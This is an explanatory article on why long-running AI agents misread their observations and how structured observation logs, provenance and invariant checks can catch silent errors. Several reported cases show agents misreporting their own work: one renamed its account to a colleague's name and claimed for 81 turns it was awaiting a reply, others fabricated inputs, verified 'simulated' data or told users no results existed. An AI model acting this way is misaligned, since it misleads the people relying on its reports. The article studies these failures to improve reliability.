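# How long-running AI agents misread their observations, and what structured observation logs can do about it

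## What does a long-running agent observe, and what is an observation log?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a design for organising long-running work, notes that coding agents can already work on a single project for hours. Other agents watch over equipment or run errands for weeks. An agent learns about the world only through its sensors. A sensor is any channel that returns information, such as a thermometer, a web search, a file, a database or another agent, and an observation is what a sensor returns. The longer an agent runs, the more it relies on observations it made long ago and now holds only as notes or summaries, and a mistake in those is hard to spot. One proposed remedy is an observation log, a lasting record with fixed fields for each observation, kept separate from the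 agent's conclusions.

Suppose an agent monitors a vaccine store that must stay between 2 and 8 °C. Two probes, A and B, report the temperature every hour. A gateway, the small computer that passes readings on to the network, also publishes their mean, C. The agent reads all three numbers, raises an alarm if the vaccines are at risk, and writes a short summary to its memory once a day. Anyone deciding a month later whether to throw the vaccines away will probably start from those summaries.

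### How the agent runs

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software assembles a prompt from the instructions and the history so far and sends it to the model. The model outputs either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to run. If it outputs a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating until the model gives a final answer. The model has no information beyond that prompt and what it learned in training.

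The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs the tools, builds the prompt and stores the records. Writers define "agent" differently. Bolin uses "agent" and "harness" for the same thing, while *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts the model and the harness together as the agent. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, uses "agent" only for the part that chooses the next action. This last definition is the most useful for questions about observations because it separates the agent from the harness, which can record a thermometer reading without a language model rewording it first.

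A prompt cannot grow forever, because every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens (words and word fragments) that the prompt and answer can total in one call. Three temperature readings an hour add up to more than 26,000 a year, so the vaccine agent's harness eventually has to remove something from the prompt.

The usual method is compaction, which replaces the older part of the context with a shorter summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes the summary. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, the model keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs, discards tool outputs that look redundant, and continues with the summary and the five most recently accessed files. The post also warns that aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later. In Codex, the compacted history includes an encrypted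 item, so an operator cannot directly read everything that was kept.

A milder method clears old tool results and leaves the rest alone. Anthropic's post recommends it for calls deep in the history: "why would the agent need to see the raw result again?" This reasoning mostly holds for a coding agent, which can reopen the file. A short developer guide from Anthropic describes the method as dropping results that the agent can fetch again. But an agent can't fetch a past temperature reading, such as one from 3 a.m. last Tuesday, unless something stored it.

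Agents also write to external memory, which consists of files or databases outside the context window that they reread later. In Anthropic's example, an agent playing Pokémon kept tallies over thousands of game steps. After its context was emptied, it read its notes and continued training its Pokémon. The vaccine agent's daily summary is also a form of external memory. An agent can also delegate part of its job to a sub-agent with a separate context window. The sub-agent may work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand, which the lead agent receives instead of the original observations.

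Compaction, note-taking and delegation each solve a real problem. Each also puts a model's wording where a reading used to be.

### Why "long-horizon" means dependence on state

The research literature calls such work "long-horizon". Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions or actions it requires. They distinguish this from long context, which concerns how many tokens a model can attend to at once, and from long-term memory, which concerns whether a system still has information from earlier steps or sessions. These properties don't always occur together. For example, a model with a very large context window has no long-term memory if it starts each session without any information from earlier ones.

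Wang and colleagues call a task long-horizon when its outcome depends materially on keeping state, maintaining dependencies or recovering across repeated interactions. They set no step count, partly because the observed length of a run often reflects error. Repeated failures can turn a 20-operation task into an 80-operation one. Chen and colleagues can answer that they count the steps a task requires, not the extra steps an agent takes. But a recorded run that Wang and colleagues discuss gives a better reason to look at state.

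An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run contains 98 actions over 22 minutes, but only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent. The run failed because the agent falsely believed the question had reached Alex and never checked.

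If an agent converts 10,000 thermometer readings from Fahrenheit to Celsius, a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. Each temperature check of the vaccine store is just as simple, but whether the agent can tell if a vial is safe on day 30 depends on what it retained about day 3. *LongHorizon-Harness* likewise places the difficulty in the sequence of dependent actions rather than in any single step. *State-Aware Runtime for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) attributes many failures to unstable state and uncontrolled memory, though it is a conceptual paper and doesn't measure this. Length also matters. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, found that failures compound nonlinearly as tasks get longer. Each additional step is another chance to make an error, and the error can affect later steps if the agent retains it.

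### Observations and inferences

An observation is what a sensor returned at a given time in answer to a given request, before anyone interprets it. An inference is a claim that the agent derives from observations. "Probe B returned 9.3 at 14:00" is an observation, while "the store is too warm" and "probe B is broken" are inferences. Even if probe B is broken, it did return 9.3, so the observation is a true record of a bad reading. Whoever finds the fault can withdraw the inference that the store is too warm without changing the record.

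In practice, observation and inference quickly get mixed together. *AMA-Bench* (2026), a test of agent memory, includes an agent that moves through a simulated space. Its first view contains a yellow box, a purple box and a green ball. After one step forward, the view contains the yellow box and the green ball. The memory entry for these two views adds that the purple box is no longer in sight and, under the label "Inference", that its disappearance suggests progress. The disappearance itself comes from comparing the two views and is not in either one. The inference is probably right, but it is wrong if the second view happened to be incomplete, and checking that would require the two original views.

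Most memory systems do not supply the label. In *Hindsight is 20/20*, Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025) say that agents cannot tell what they have observed from what they believe, and propose a memory with separate stores for facts, experiences and opinions. They give the name "observation" to a fourth store, which holds summaries synthesised from several facts. In their example, the stored fact is that Alice works at Google on the AI team, and the "observation" is that she is a software engineer specialising in machine learning. That is an inference in the sense used above, because many people on AI teams are not software engineers.

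### Four ways to go wrong

Suppose at 14:00 on day 12 probe A returns 4.1 °C and probe B returns 9.3 °C, so the gateway publishes 6.7 °C for C. The store is actually at 9.3 °C. Probe A got stuck two days ago and has returned 4.1 °C ever since, each time with a normal status.

Probe A is a case of silent sensor error, which is a wrong or misleading reading that arrives in valid form with no error signal. Web services produce these errors too. *SilentProbe* (Ye and Dang, 2026) points out that an agent querying a web service cannot tell "no records match" from "the server did not understand part of the question", because the service returns an ordinary success response in both cases.

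Smoothed-over disagreement occurs when observations conflict and the agent averages them, drops one or otherwise settles the conflict without reporting it. The two probes' readings differ by more than five degrees, but a summary that gives the temperature as 6.7 °C, within range, omits that difference. In this store, the gateway has already averaged the readings before the agent starts.

Double counting means treating several records from one source as independent evidence. If the agent writes that two of three sensors are in range, it has counted probe A's frozen reading twice, since C contains only information already in A and B. A source family is all the records that descend from one original observation, however they are worded. C belongs to the families of both A's and B's readings, as does any note the agent copies from C.

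The remaining failure happens when data are missing. Suppose probe B loses its network connection for three hours at night, but the daily summary still gives a temperature from B for those hours. This is confabulation, which means stating as fact a value that the agent never obtained or that its data do not support. Many papers call it fabrication. Wang and colleagues distinguish it from cases where an agent misreads or drops an observation that it did have. The distinction is useful because only those cases have an original reading to go back to.

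### A diary entry and a record

An agent that keeps loose notes might write this about the afternoon of day 12:

> Checked the store this afternoon. All sensors normal, about 6.7 °C, no action needed.

A structured record of one observation from the same hour, with only five fields, looks like this:

| Time | Source | Request | Status | Raw value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 12, 14:00 | Probe B | Current temperature, °C | OK | 9.3 |

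C did return the 6.7 in the diary entry, but the entry does not name the sensor, and "normal" and "no action needed" are inferences. Someone rereading the entry a month later cannot recover the 9.3. The record contains much less interpretation, and a very simple program can compare its last field with the upper limit of 8 and raise an alarm. The request field matters because an empty reply means little without the question. The status field shows when a reading is missing. When probe B is off the network, for example, the row has the status "no reply" and no value.

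Five fields do not expose every problem. The frozen probe produces a column of 4.1s marked OK, although two days of identical values should raise suspicion. A row for C also doesn't show that C is a mean. Showing that requires provenance, a record of where an item came from and what it was derived from. A working log needs other fields too.

### Who reads the log, and when

Most agent logs are for the people who operate the agents. *AgentTrace* (2026), for example, proposes a schema that turns events during a run into structured records of the agent's deliberations, its operations and its dealings with outside services. People read an operator's trace like this after the run, typically to find out what went wrong. An observation log is also used during the run, by the agent itself and by automatic checks, so somebody might be able to move the vaccines on day 12 instead of an investigator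 explaining on day 40 why they spoiled.

An observation log differs from a debugging log more in how it is used than in what it contains. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the same records being used for debugging and audits and also fed back into the running agent. Anthropic's commercial service already works this way. According to *Scaling Managed Agents*, its harness appends every event to a session log outside the context window, and the agent can fetch any part of it, such as the few events before a particular action. Anthropic's stated reason is that it is hard to know which tokens future turns will need, so irreversible choices about what to keep can cause failures. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) adds that the log also gives developers a timeline, and that a scheduled process uses it to revise the agent's memories between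 sessions. These are a vendor's accounts of its own product, and their performance tests measure how fast the agent starts to respond, not how often it misreads something.

Automatic checks can act even sooner. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) describes a harness that tests every tool result during the run. When a result breaks a rule that a correct service could never break, the harness withholds the values and tells the agent which ones it could not verify.

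In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish what happened in a run, what influenced an outcome and what supports a claim. A log that records every event in order captures the first but often leaves the last implicit. The vaccine log, for example, may well show that the agent read 6.7 and then wrote "normal", but not whether 6.7 justified "normal".

"Structured observation logging" is therefore a name for a family of practices, and no single standard defines it. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, reviewed 90 studies and needed ten criteria to compare where, what and how different systems log. They also warn that two logs with the same structure need not mean the same thing. The relatives differ a good deal:

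- In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), the agent adds one record of its choice and the outcome after each training task, to a file that nobody rewrites or condenses.
- Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FlowState*, let the agent work from condensed notes on the state of the task, with references back to the raw tool outputs.
- *WorldLines* (2026) gives a household robot a permanent track of events and a separate track of beliefs. If Bob reports that the laptop is on the sofa, the robot keeps the report and marks the belief as less reliable than one based on seeing the laptop.

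Some systems use the term "observation log" for a different kind of record. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which presents a competing design, lists a product called Mastra whose "in-context observation log" overwrites its earlier contents and retains no provenance once the agent has reflected on them. Nobody could recover the 9.3 from such a log.

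## Why do early errors last through a long run?

The usual explanation for why agents fail on long tasks is that small chances of error add up over many steps. If an agent gets each step wrong with probability p, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing n steps without a mistake is (1 − p)^n. With an error rate of 1%, that chance falls below one half at 69 steps. A vaccine agent that misjudged one hourly check in a hundred would probably make a mistake before the end of its third day.

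*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) solves the same formula for length. If p is the error rate per step, an agent can complete about ln(s) / ln(1 − p) steps with probability s. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% therefore increases the number of steps an agent has a 50% chance of completing from 69 to 693, although a short test would barely show the improvement.

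Both calculations assume that a single error makes the task fail, and that the error rate doesn't depend on what happened before. The first assumption makes the formula too pessimistic, because agents repair some of their mistakes. The second causes more trouble for an agent that runs for weeks, because such an agent reuses its earlier conclusions. If the vaccine agent wrongly writes "store normal" in its summary on day 12, it starts day 13 with a false belief, and it can reason correctly from that belief for a month and still be wrong about the vaccines.

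### One mistake makes the next more likely

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used human labels for each step of more than 2,400 agent runs. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, which here means work in a terminal, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%.

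Some of that jump may only reflect task difficulty. Wang and colleagues point out in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* that errors are not randomly assigned to runs. Hard tasks produce more errors throughout, so one wrong step is partly a sign that the task is hard.

Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by inserting the errors themselves. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. Each turn named one word, and the model added that word's number to a running total, which took no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Very large models were almost perfect after an error-free history, but they also got worse after a faulty one.

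Models that reason at length before answering did not have this problem. At turn 100, Qwen3 models in thinking mode were about as accurate when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. Most current agents run on models like these, so the tendency of earlier errors to cause later ones may matter less than it did in 2025. But the test scores each update separately, so a model that correctly adds 7 to a wrong total gets full marks, and a good score doesn't show that the total is right.

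In real runs, too, a step can be correct while the state is wrong. Rahman and colleagues judge each step by what the agent knew at the time, and in 84.1% of failed runs the last step looked correct on its own. Only 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake went on to solve the task. When nothing was visibly broken, the agent caught its own mistake in about one in seven runs.

Recovery depended heavily on external feedback. Software agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed the errors. Computer-use agents usually noticed the mistake but solved the task only 19% of the time. A vaccine store is closer to the computer-use case, since no test fails when the agent writes 6.7 °C in its summary.

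Early mistakes don't explain every failure. Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point in about 43% of the failed runs, where the failure built up gradually.

### Following an error through 95 failed runs

Wang and colleagues traced how errors spread through 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. For each run, they filled in an "episode record" that follows the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. Their worked example, which is not one of the 95, is the run in which an agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner".

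| Part of the record | What it covers | In the "Alex Turner" run |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The step where the error entered, and its kind | The agent decides to rename an account instead of searching the staff directory |
| Propagation | Where agents reused the wrong state | The misdirected message leads to the belief that Alex has the question |
| Evidence | Anything that contradicted the error, and what agents did with it | Two observations showed the problem, and the agent used neither |
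| Detection | Who flagged a problem | Nobody |
| Response | What followed, and whether it removed the wrong state | Nothing |
| Symptom | Where the failure became visible | 81 turns of waiting |

Returning the agent to an earlier checkpoint would not have fully fixed this run, because the renamed account is in the company's chat system and would have kept its wrong name.

Errors in the 95 runs began early, at a median of 18% of the way through, and the median gap before the visible failure was another 67% of the run. In 42% of runs, the most common case, the agent had adequate information but made a wrong decision. Another 26% began with a fabrication, such as when an agent gave a tool a placeholder instead of a real access key and continued without the input it needed. Misread or dropped observations started the errors in only ten runs (11%), but those errors took longer to surface, a median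 of 8.5 steps compared with 5 for fabrications. In 74 of the 95 runs, agents kept the wrong state and used it again.

In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on the evidence. Usually it was in an agent's input, but the agent never mentioned it. In 19 runs, an agent mentioned the evidence but carried on. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

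An agent or a tool flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs. No response fully removed the wrong state, although four removed part of it. Typically, an agent noticed it was in a loop but made a new plan from the same false belief, so the loop came back in a different form.

That last result is less alarming than it sounds, because Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs, and within those only at faults whose consequences lasted to the end. A fully repaired fault could hardly qualify. But in most of the 11 runs where they placed the origin of the failure later than existing human labels did, the agent had fixed the earlier mistake and failed because of a different one. The selection of failed runs also affects the 88%, though less, because runs in which the agent heeds the evidence are more likely to succeed and so be left out of the sample. Neither figure measures how often agents ignore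 evidence in general. The 72% is more reliable, and it means that most of these failed runs already contained information the agent could have used to correct the error.

Claude, Anthropic's language model, did the annotation, and the researchers report no human check of its records. Humans had already labeled the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and Claude's origin fell within one step of that label in 59% of them. The two need not match exactly, because the decisive mistake can come after the origin. Claude also read each run to the end before annotating it, and a contradiction is easier to spot once you know the outcome.

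The runs come from older public collections in which teams of agents answer questions or write programs. None involves a single agent working alone or a system in production for months. Many are short; the 59 runs from the CaptainAgent system, for example, had a median length of nine steps.

Some of the failures began outside the agents. In 26 of the 58 runs in one part of Who&When, a public collection, a content filter at the model provider shut down the lead agent. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The collection's human annotators blamed a different agent in 21 of the 25, usually the one that browses the web. Wang and colleagues found this with a simple text search, so it doesn't depend on Claude's judgement. A source field on the final answer would have shown that no agent produced it.

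### What changes as tasks get longer

If long runs fail because of retained errors, the mix of failures should change as tasks get longer. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called HORIZON to study this. They took tasks they had confirmed were solvable and lengthened them by inserting necessary steps or chaining several tasks together. They then collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms.

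On the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% at the shortest length to 41%, 26% and 7% at the next three. If each level had added one more subtask as easy as the first, and errors were independent, the rate at the fourth level would have been about 74%. Misremembered observations can't explain this drop, because the model wrote its whole plan in advance and received no observations while a simulator carried it out.

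Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer, but their published breakdowns don't show this shift because they sort failures by domain and model, not by task length. Planning errors were the largest group for both models, at 64.9% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 46.5% of Claude's. Memory limits accounted for 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures and only 2.2% of Claude's, so their importance depends a good deal on the model.

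HORIZON also has a category for early mistakes that later steps build on. It covers 0.1% of failures on the operating-system tasks and none elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' finding that agents reused a wrong state in 74 of 95 runs. The likely explanation is that the two studies classify errors differently. HORIZON sorts failures by type, so a bad plan that spoils twenty later steps can count only as a planning error. Wang and colleagues recorded the kind of error and its reuse separately.

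Labeling a run by its type of failure can also obscure where it needed correction. The label "incorrect verification" applied to 44 of the 95 runs. Sixteen of those began with a wrong decision, sixteen with a fabrication, six with a garbled handoff between agents, four with a misread observation and two with a defective brief. A better verifier would have needed to check something different in each group.

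### Cleaning the history can make things worse

Deleting a mistake from an agent's context doesn't undo the mistake's effects outside the context. If the vaccine agent sets the refrigerator to 14 °C when it meant 4 °C, the refrigerator stays at 14 °C even after that line is deleted from the agent's notes. In the adding experiment, models without a thinking mode did better when the researchers removed the earlier turns. That result seems to support deleting mistakes, but the mistakes in that experiment existed only in the history.

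*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested such cases. In the first experiment's benchmark, an agent uses tools to look up each entry in a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues, and then fills it in. The researchers froze 319 runs in which an agent had entered a wrong value, and had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from that point with one of four versions of the history. The wrong value was still in the grid each time. The score is the share of the next two or three unfinished or wrong entries that were right at the end.

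| History given to the new model | Entries right at the end |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 50.1% |
| Unedited, plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Unedited, plus a true note giving the mistake and the right value | 65.8% |
| Falsified, so that the agent appears to have entered the right value | 43.7% |

The falsified history contained the right answer but still did more harm than leaving the history alone. Perhaps the new model treats the falsified entry as finished and never returns to it. That can't fully explain the loss, because more of it fell on other entries than on the falsified one. Pakhomov and colleagues have no mechanism for the loss on those other entries.

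Their second experiment uses AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps with a shared database. They froze an agent just after it had written to the database, then varied whether the change was really there and whether the receipt reported success or failure. A success receipt cut the share of tasks completed from 45% to 28% when the change was missing, and raised it from 38% to 49% when the change was there. The effect of the receipt clearly depended on the state of the database in six of the eight models.

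The researchers already knew the right answer and put it in the true note, but a real harness often lacks that information. The note also arrived as a user message, while the false entry appeared among the agent's own actions, and models may pay more attention to users. Finally, editing one entry is very different from testing a whole compaction system.

The mismatch also arises without tampering. In the original runs behind the first experiment, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished, but in 393 of them the grid still held a wrong value that a receipt had confirmed as set. A compaction step that keeps the receipt and drops the doubts would pass on that error in its most convincing form. A safer summary would record the mistake and whether anyone has undone its effects.

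### A record has to trigger a check

Most of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined already contained evidence that contradicted the agent's error. The agents usually had access to this evidence but overlooked it, so copying it into structured fields would not have helped much by itself. The system has to compare each new observation with the agent's current beliefs and interrupt the agent when they conflict.

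Wang and colleagues also estimated which safeguards would have addressed each error. An independent judge that reads the neglected evidence would have helped most often, in 74% of runs. Checking beliefs against the environment before acting would have helped in 43%, and recording the provenance of stored facts in 38%. Restoring the agent's own earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs, since in most of the others the agent would have repeated its faulty plan. These estimates are judgements from transcripts, and nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place.

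The 74% figure also holds only if the judge notices the evidence. When Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a run, the best found it in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs. The first mistake is harder to find in longer runs. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which tests how well models judge each step of an agent's work, found that accuracy at finding the first error dropped by 11 to 22 percentage points on the longest quarter of runs.

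Rahman and colleagues found that training on human labels helped a model with only 4 billion parameters locate mistakes better than the much larger models did. When they used this model to choose among several attempts at the same task, success on a set of terminal tasks rose from 81.8% to 90.2%.

Structure also helps locate the failing step. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that converts a run into a graph of steps with labelled fields, then has a language model check specific conditions, such as whether an action fits the purpose stated in the previous step. The method beat earlier ones at finding the failing step, but its accuracy on the harder part of Who&When still ranged only from 22% to 34%.

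Checking an observation as it arrives can be much easier than diagnosing a whole run afterwards. The program that compares each reading with the 8 °C limit could also check the latest summary and raise an alarm if a reading is too high while the summary still describes the store as normal.

The alarm also has to make the agent revise its belief that the reading is normal. Otherwise the agent may restart the gateway, read 6.7 °C again and reach the same conclusion, like the agents that made new plans around an old mistake. To withdraw the conclusion properly, the agent has to find the later notes that relied on it, which it can do only if the log links each conclusion to the observations behind it.

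A toy model by Wang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much such repairs could help. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run that already carries one has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without repair, about one run in ten gets through 100 steps without failing permanently. If a run carrying an error also has a 25% chance of clearing it at each step, about six in ten do. The numbers are invented for illustration, but the agent picks up errors at the same rate in both cases.

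## How do wrong readings pass as good ones?

Agents react to error messages more reliably than to wrong values. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, gave six models multi-step tasks in simulated services, such as a travel-booking system and a file system, and broke one tool call per run. Some broken calls returned an explicit error, such as a timeout. Others appeared to succeed but returned a wrong value of the right type, such as a number changed by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs after an explicit error and in 58.8% after a wrong value.

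The 58.8% overstates how often agents noticed the wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where Kraishan had broken nothing, partly because the simulated services produce ordinary errors. The wrong values therefore account for only about 32 percentage points. Models that reason at length before acting noticed faults 9.3 points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts, although they changed their plans more often. Adding a line to the prompt telling agents to check each result made no clear difference.

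All six models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But an account balance that is 30% too high looks like any other balance, so any model would have to compare it with something else, such as the list of transactions, to find the mistake.

### What a wrong reading looks like

Which comparison would help depends on the fault:

| Fault | Example | What the agent receives | What would expose it |
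|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck probe | A thermometer repeats its last reading | A plausible temperature | Earlier readings from the same probe |
| Drifting probe | The error grows by a tenth of a degree a week | A plausible, varying temperature | A reference of known temperature |
| Stale cache | A service returns an old copy of its data | A figure that was once right | The date of the data |
| Discarded filter | A service ignores "51 to 200 employees" | Too many results | The same search without the filter |
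| Unknown term | A service knows "vp" but not "vice_president" | No results | The same search with a term known to work |
| Silent change of meaning | A search for certified pre-owned cars becomes one for used cars | Good results for another question | The user's original request |

*Tureis* (2026), which presents a fault-tolerance system for smart homes, defines a stuck sensor as one whose readings stay constant for longer than expected. Drift, a deviation that builds up slowly, is harder to detect because a drifting sensor still responds to real changes, such as somebody opening the door.

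An agent can misread a tool's response even when it includes the date of the data. In one *AgentCheck* (2026) test, a user asked for the most recent population figure, and the tool returned 1.21 billion from a 2011 census instead of 1.43 billion for 2024. The response included the year, but three of the five agents presented the old figure as current.

### One search, four ways

*SilentProbe*, by Li, Guo, Ye and Dang, gives a good example of responses with no clue that anything is wrong. The researchers sent four nearly identical searches to a commercial service that finds people by job and employer, using its API (the interface through which programs send requests). All four calls returned a success code and no error.

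| Call | Company size | Seniority | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | vp | 28,417 |
| 2 | 51,200 | vice_president | 0 |
| 3 | 51-200 | vp | 160,884 |
| 4 | (left out) | vp | 160,884 |

This service uses "vp" for vice president and a comma between the two ends of a range, so only call 1 runs the intended search. Call 2 returned zero results, which makes it look as if companies of this size have no vice presidents. In call 3, the service dropped the size filter because of the hyphen, which is why the count is the same as in call 4. A careful agent might be suspicious of the zero but probably not of the 160,884, although most of those results come from companies of the wrong size.

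The researchers automated this kind of comparison in the method that they call SilentProbe. For each parameter, it makes a base call without the parameter, a second call with a valid value, and a third with an altered value of the kind a language model might plausibly write, such as a synonym or a plural. Two results count as the same if they have the same total and the same first five rows. The verdict on the altered call follows from these rules:

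- If the service rejects it, that is an honest error.
- If its result matches that of the valid call, the service understood the variant and nothing is wrong.
- If it returns nothing although the valid call returned something, the service has turned an unknown term into an empty result.
- If its result matches that of the base call, the service has discarded the filter.
- If it returns anything else, the service has reinterpreted the value.

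In the table above, the test of company size uses call 4 as the base, call 1 for the valid value and call 3 for the altered value. The verdict is that the filter was discarded.

The method can't test a parameter if a valid value gives the same result as no value in a given search, because the altered call then can't reveal anything. Li, Guo and colleagues excluded 42 of 135 parameters for this reason, and another 22 because the service rejected the supposedly valid value. Some of the 42 may be filters that the service always ignores, so the true failure rate could be higher than the one they report.

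The study scored 219 altered calls to services from 27 vendors. The outcome depended on how the vendor had published its rules. Some rules are in the schema, the machine-readable description of what an API accepts, for example as a list of allowed values. Others appear only in the written documentation. Excluding altered calls that the services understood, all 111 calls that broke a schema rule returned an explicit error, while 44 of the 61 that broke a rule stated only in prose failed silently.

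The perfect score is less surprising given that Li, Guo and colleagues reached the vendors through Monid, a platform that checks each request against the schema before passing it on. Monid's validator raised 110 of the 111 errors, so those requests never reached a vendor. The result shows that a schema works when something enforces it, but it gives almost no evidence of how vendors with good schemas would handle bad requests themselves.

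The researchers disclose that they are also affiliated with the company behind Monid, and their finding favours what Monid sells, a strict validator between agents and vendors. But their audit of 2,501 public API descriptions doesn't depend on the platform. Only 15.2% of the 721,320 parameters had any machine-checkable rule, and 40.1% of the descriptions stated at least one rule only in prose.

### What agents did with the empty results

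Li, Guo and colleagues then gave some of these services to twelve language models. One parameter took the name of a department and accepted 18 terms, but the documentation gave only one example, "executive". When a task needed a different department, such as information security, the models did not use an accepted term in any of their 88 attempts.

In another test, 94 full runs ended with an empty result. The agent tried another value in only 11 of them (12%), and none of those retries returned a result. One agent tried "information security", then "security", then "cybersecurity", but the accepted term was "it". Counting only retries as detection is rather strict, because most of the final answers expressed some doubt. Still, 41% told the user that no such people existed, and 28% did so without any hedge.

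Putting the accepted terms into the schema cut the misses from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. This fix is very easy, but the 0 may overstate how well it works. One of the tasks was to find engineers, and engineering is not among the 17 accepted departments that the researchers list. A model that has to choose from the list will pick something close, perhaps "it", and get plenty of results. SilentProbe would pass that search even though the results answer a different question.

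The researchers found the same problem, which they call a semantic downgrade, in a car-sales service. The documentation gave a vehicle's condition as "used or new". When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models searched for used ones in all 23 attempts. In this case the schema fix worked, because the service had a term for certified cars that the documentation left out. No mechanical comparison of results can detect a semantic downgrade. Someone has to compare the query with what the user wanted, so a log needs to record both.

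The silent zeros appeared where the accepted terms were both undocumented and hard to guess. One voice service documented none of its language codes, but every model correctly wrote "en" for English, which is a public standard.

### Between the database and the agent

Readings often pass through several layers of software before reaching an agent, and each layer can lose information. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for such losses in ToolUniverse, which connects AI agents to scientific databases and programs. The agent calls a wrapper, a small program that translates its request and calls the underlying database's API, which then queries the database.

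Singh and colleagues used a language model to find likely faults and write tests for them. They then checked 198 test cases on 15 databases by hand and confirmed 91 failures. They traced 52 to the API, 25 to the wrapper, and 11 to the databases themselves or the agent's interpretation, but couldn't place the other three.

A typical wrapper failure involves ClinVar, a public archive that links genetic variants to diseases. Several laboratories may submit a judgement on the same variant, and ClinVar's API includes a field showing which submissions count towards the overall classification. The wrapper omits that field, so the agent receives a list of judgements that looks complete but can't tell which ones count.

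An agent can also misread a value that arrives intact. ChIP-Atlas, a database of protein binding sites, scores each site as −10 × log10(Q), where Q is a measure of statistical significance, so a score of 50 means Q = 0.00001. One agent had the right numbers but described them as general confidence scores.

Singh and colleagues wrote their 198 tests to target faults they already suspected, so the 91 failures can't be read as a failure rate. They also sort the failures by layer a little loosely. They define one kind of wrapper failure as a function that the API offers and the wrapper lacks, but one of their examples is a function that they say the API lacks too. A few such cases wouldn't change the main finding that most of the losses happened before the agent received anything. A log that stores only what the agent received would contain the same incomplete ClinVar list, so the harness should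 store the API's raw response as well.

### Can a second model catch the error?

A popular safeguard is to have another language model review each tool result. *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (Wright, Tsay and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM component that reads the user's question and the tool's response, then judges whether the call accomplished its purpose fully, partially or not at all. Adding this component nearly doubled one measure of the agent's success rate on a benchmark of database queries.

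IBM's component looks for responses such as "Service under maintenance" that arrive with a success code. A model can detect these failures by reading the text, but a wrong count comes with no such text. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* tested this harder case by asking agents to count the records in a catalogue that met two or three conditions. The API returned only a number, and the researchers made it misapply the conditions. Seven open-weight models gave a wrong count in 74.0% of runs. Adding a judge model reduced that only to 71.7%, or to 70.8% when the harness blocked every result that the judge rejected.

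The researchers' own method, SilentGuard, gets its evidence by sending the API extra queries. It relies on invariants, which are relations that must hold if the API answers correctly. For counts, let G be a set of conditions, C one further condition and N the number of matching records. Then:

N(G and C) + N(G and not C) = N(G)

Suppose a catalogue has 100 tumour samples, of which 60 passed quality control. An agent queries the number of tumour samples that passed, but the API ignores the quality-control condition and returns 100. SilentGuard then queries the number that did not pass and the total number of tumour samples, and the API returns 100 for both. The first two counts should add up to the total, but they add up to 200, so at least one of the three answers must be wrong. This check does not require the true count.

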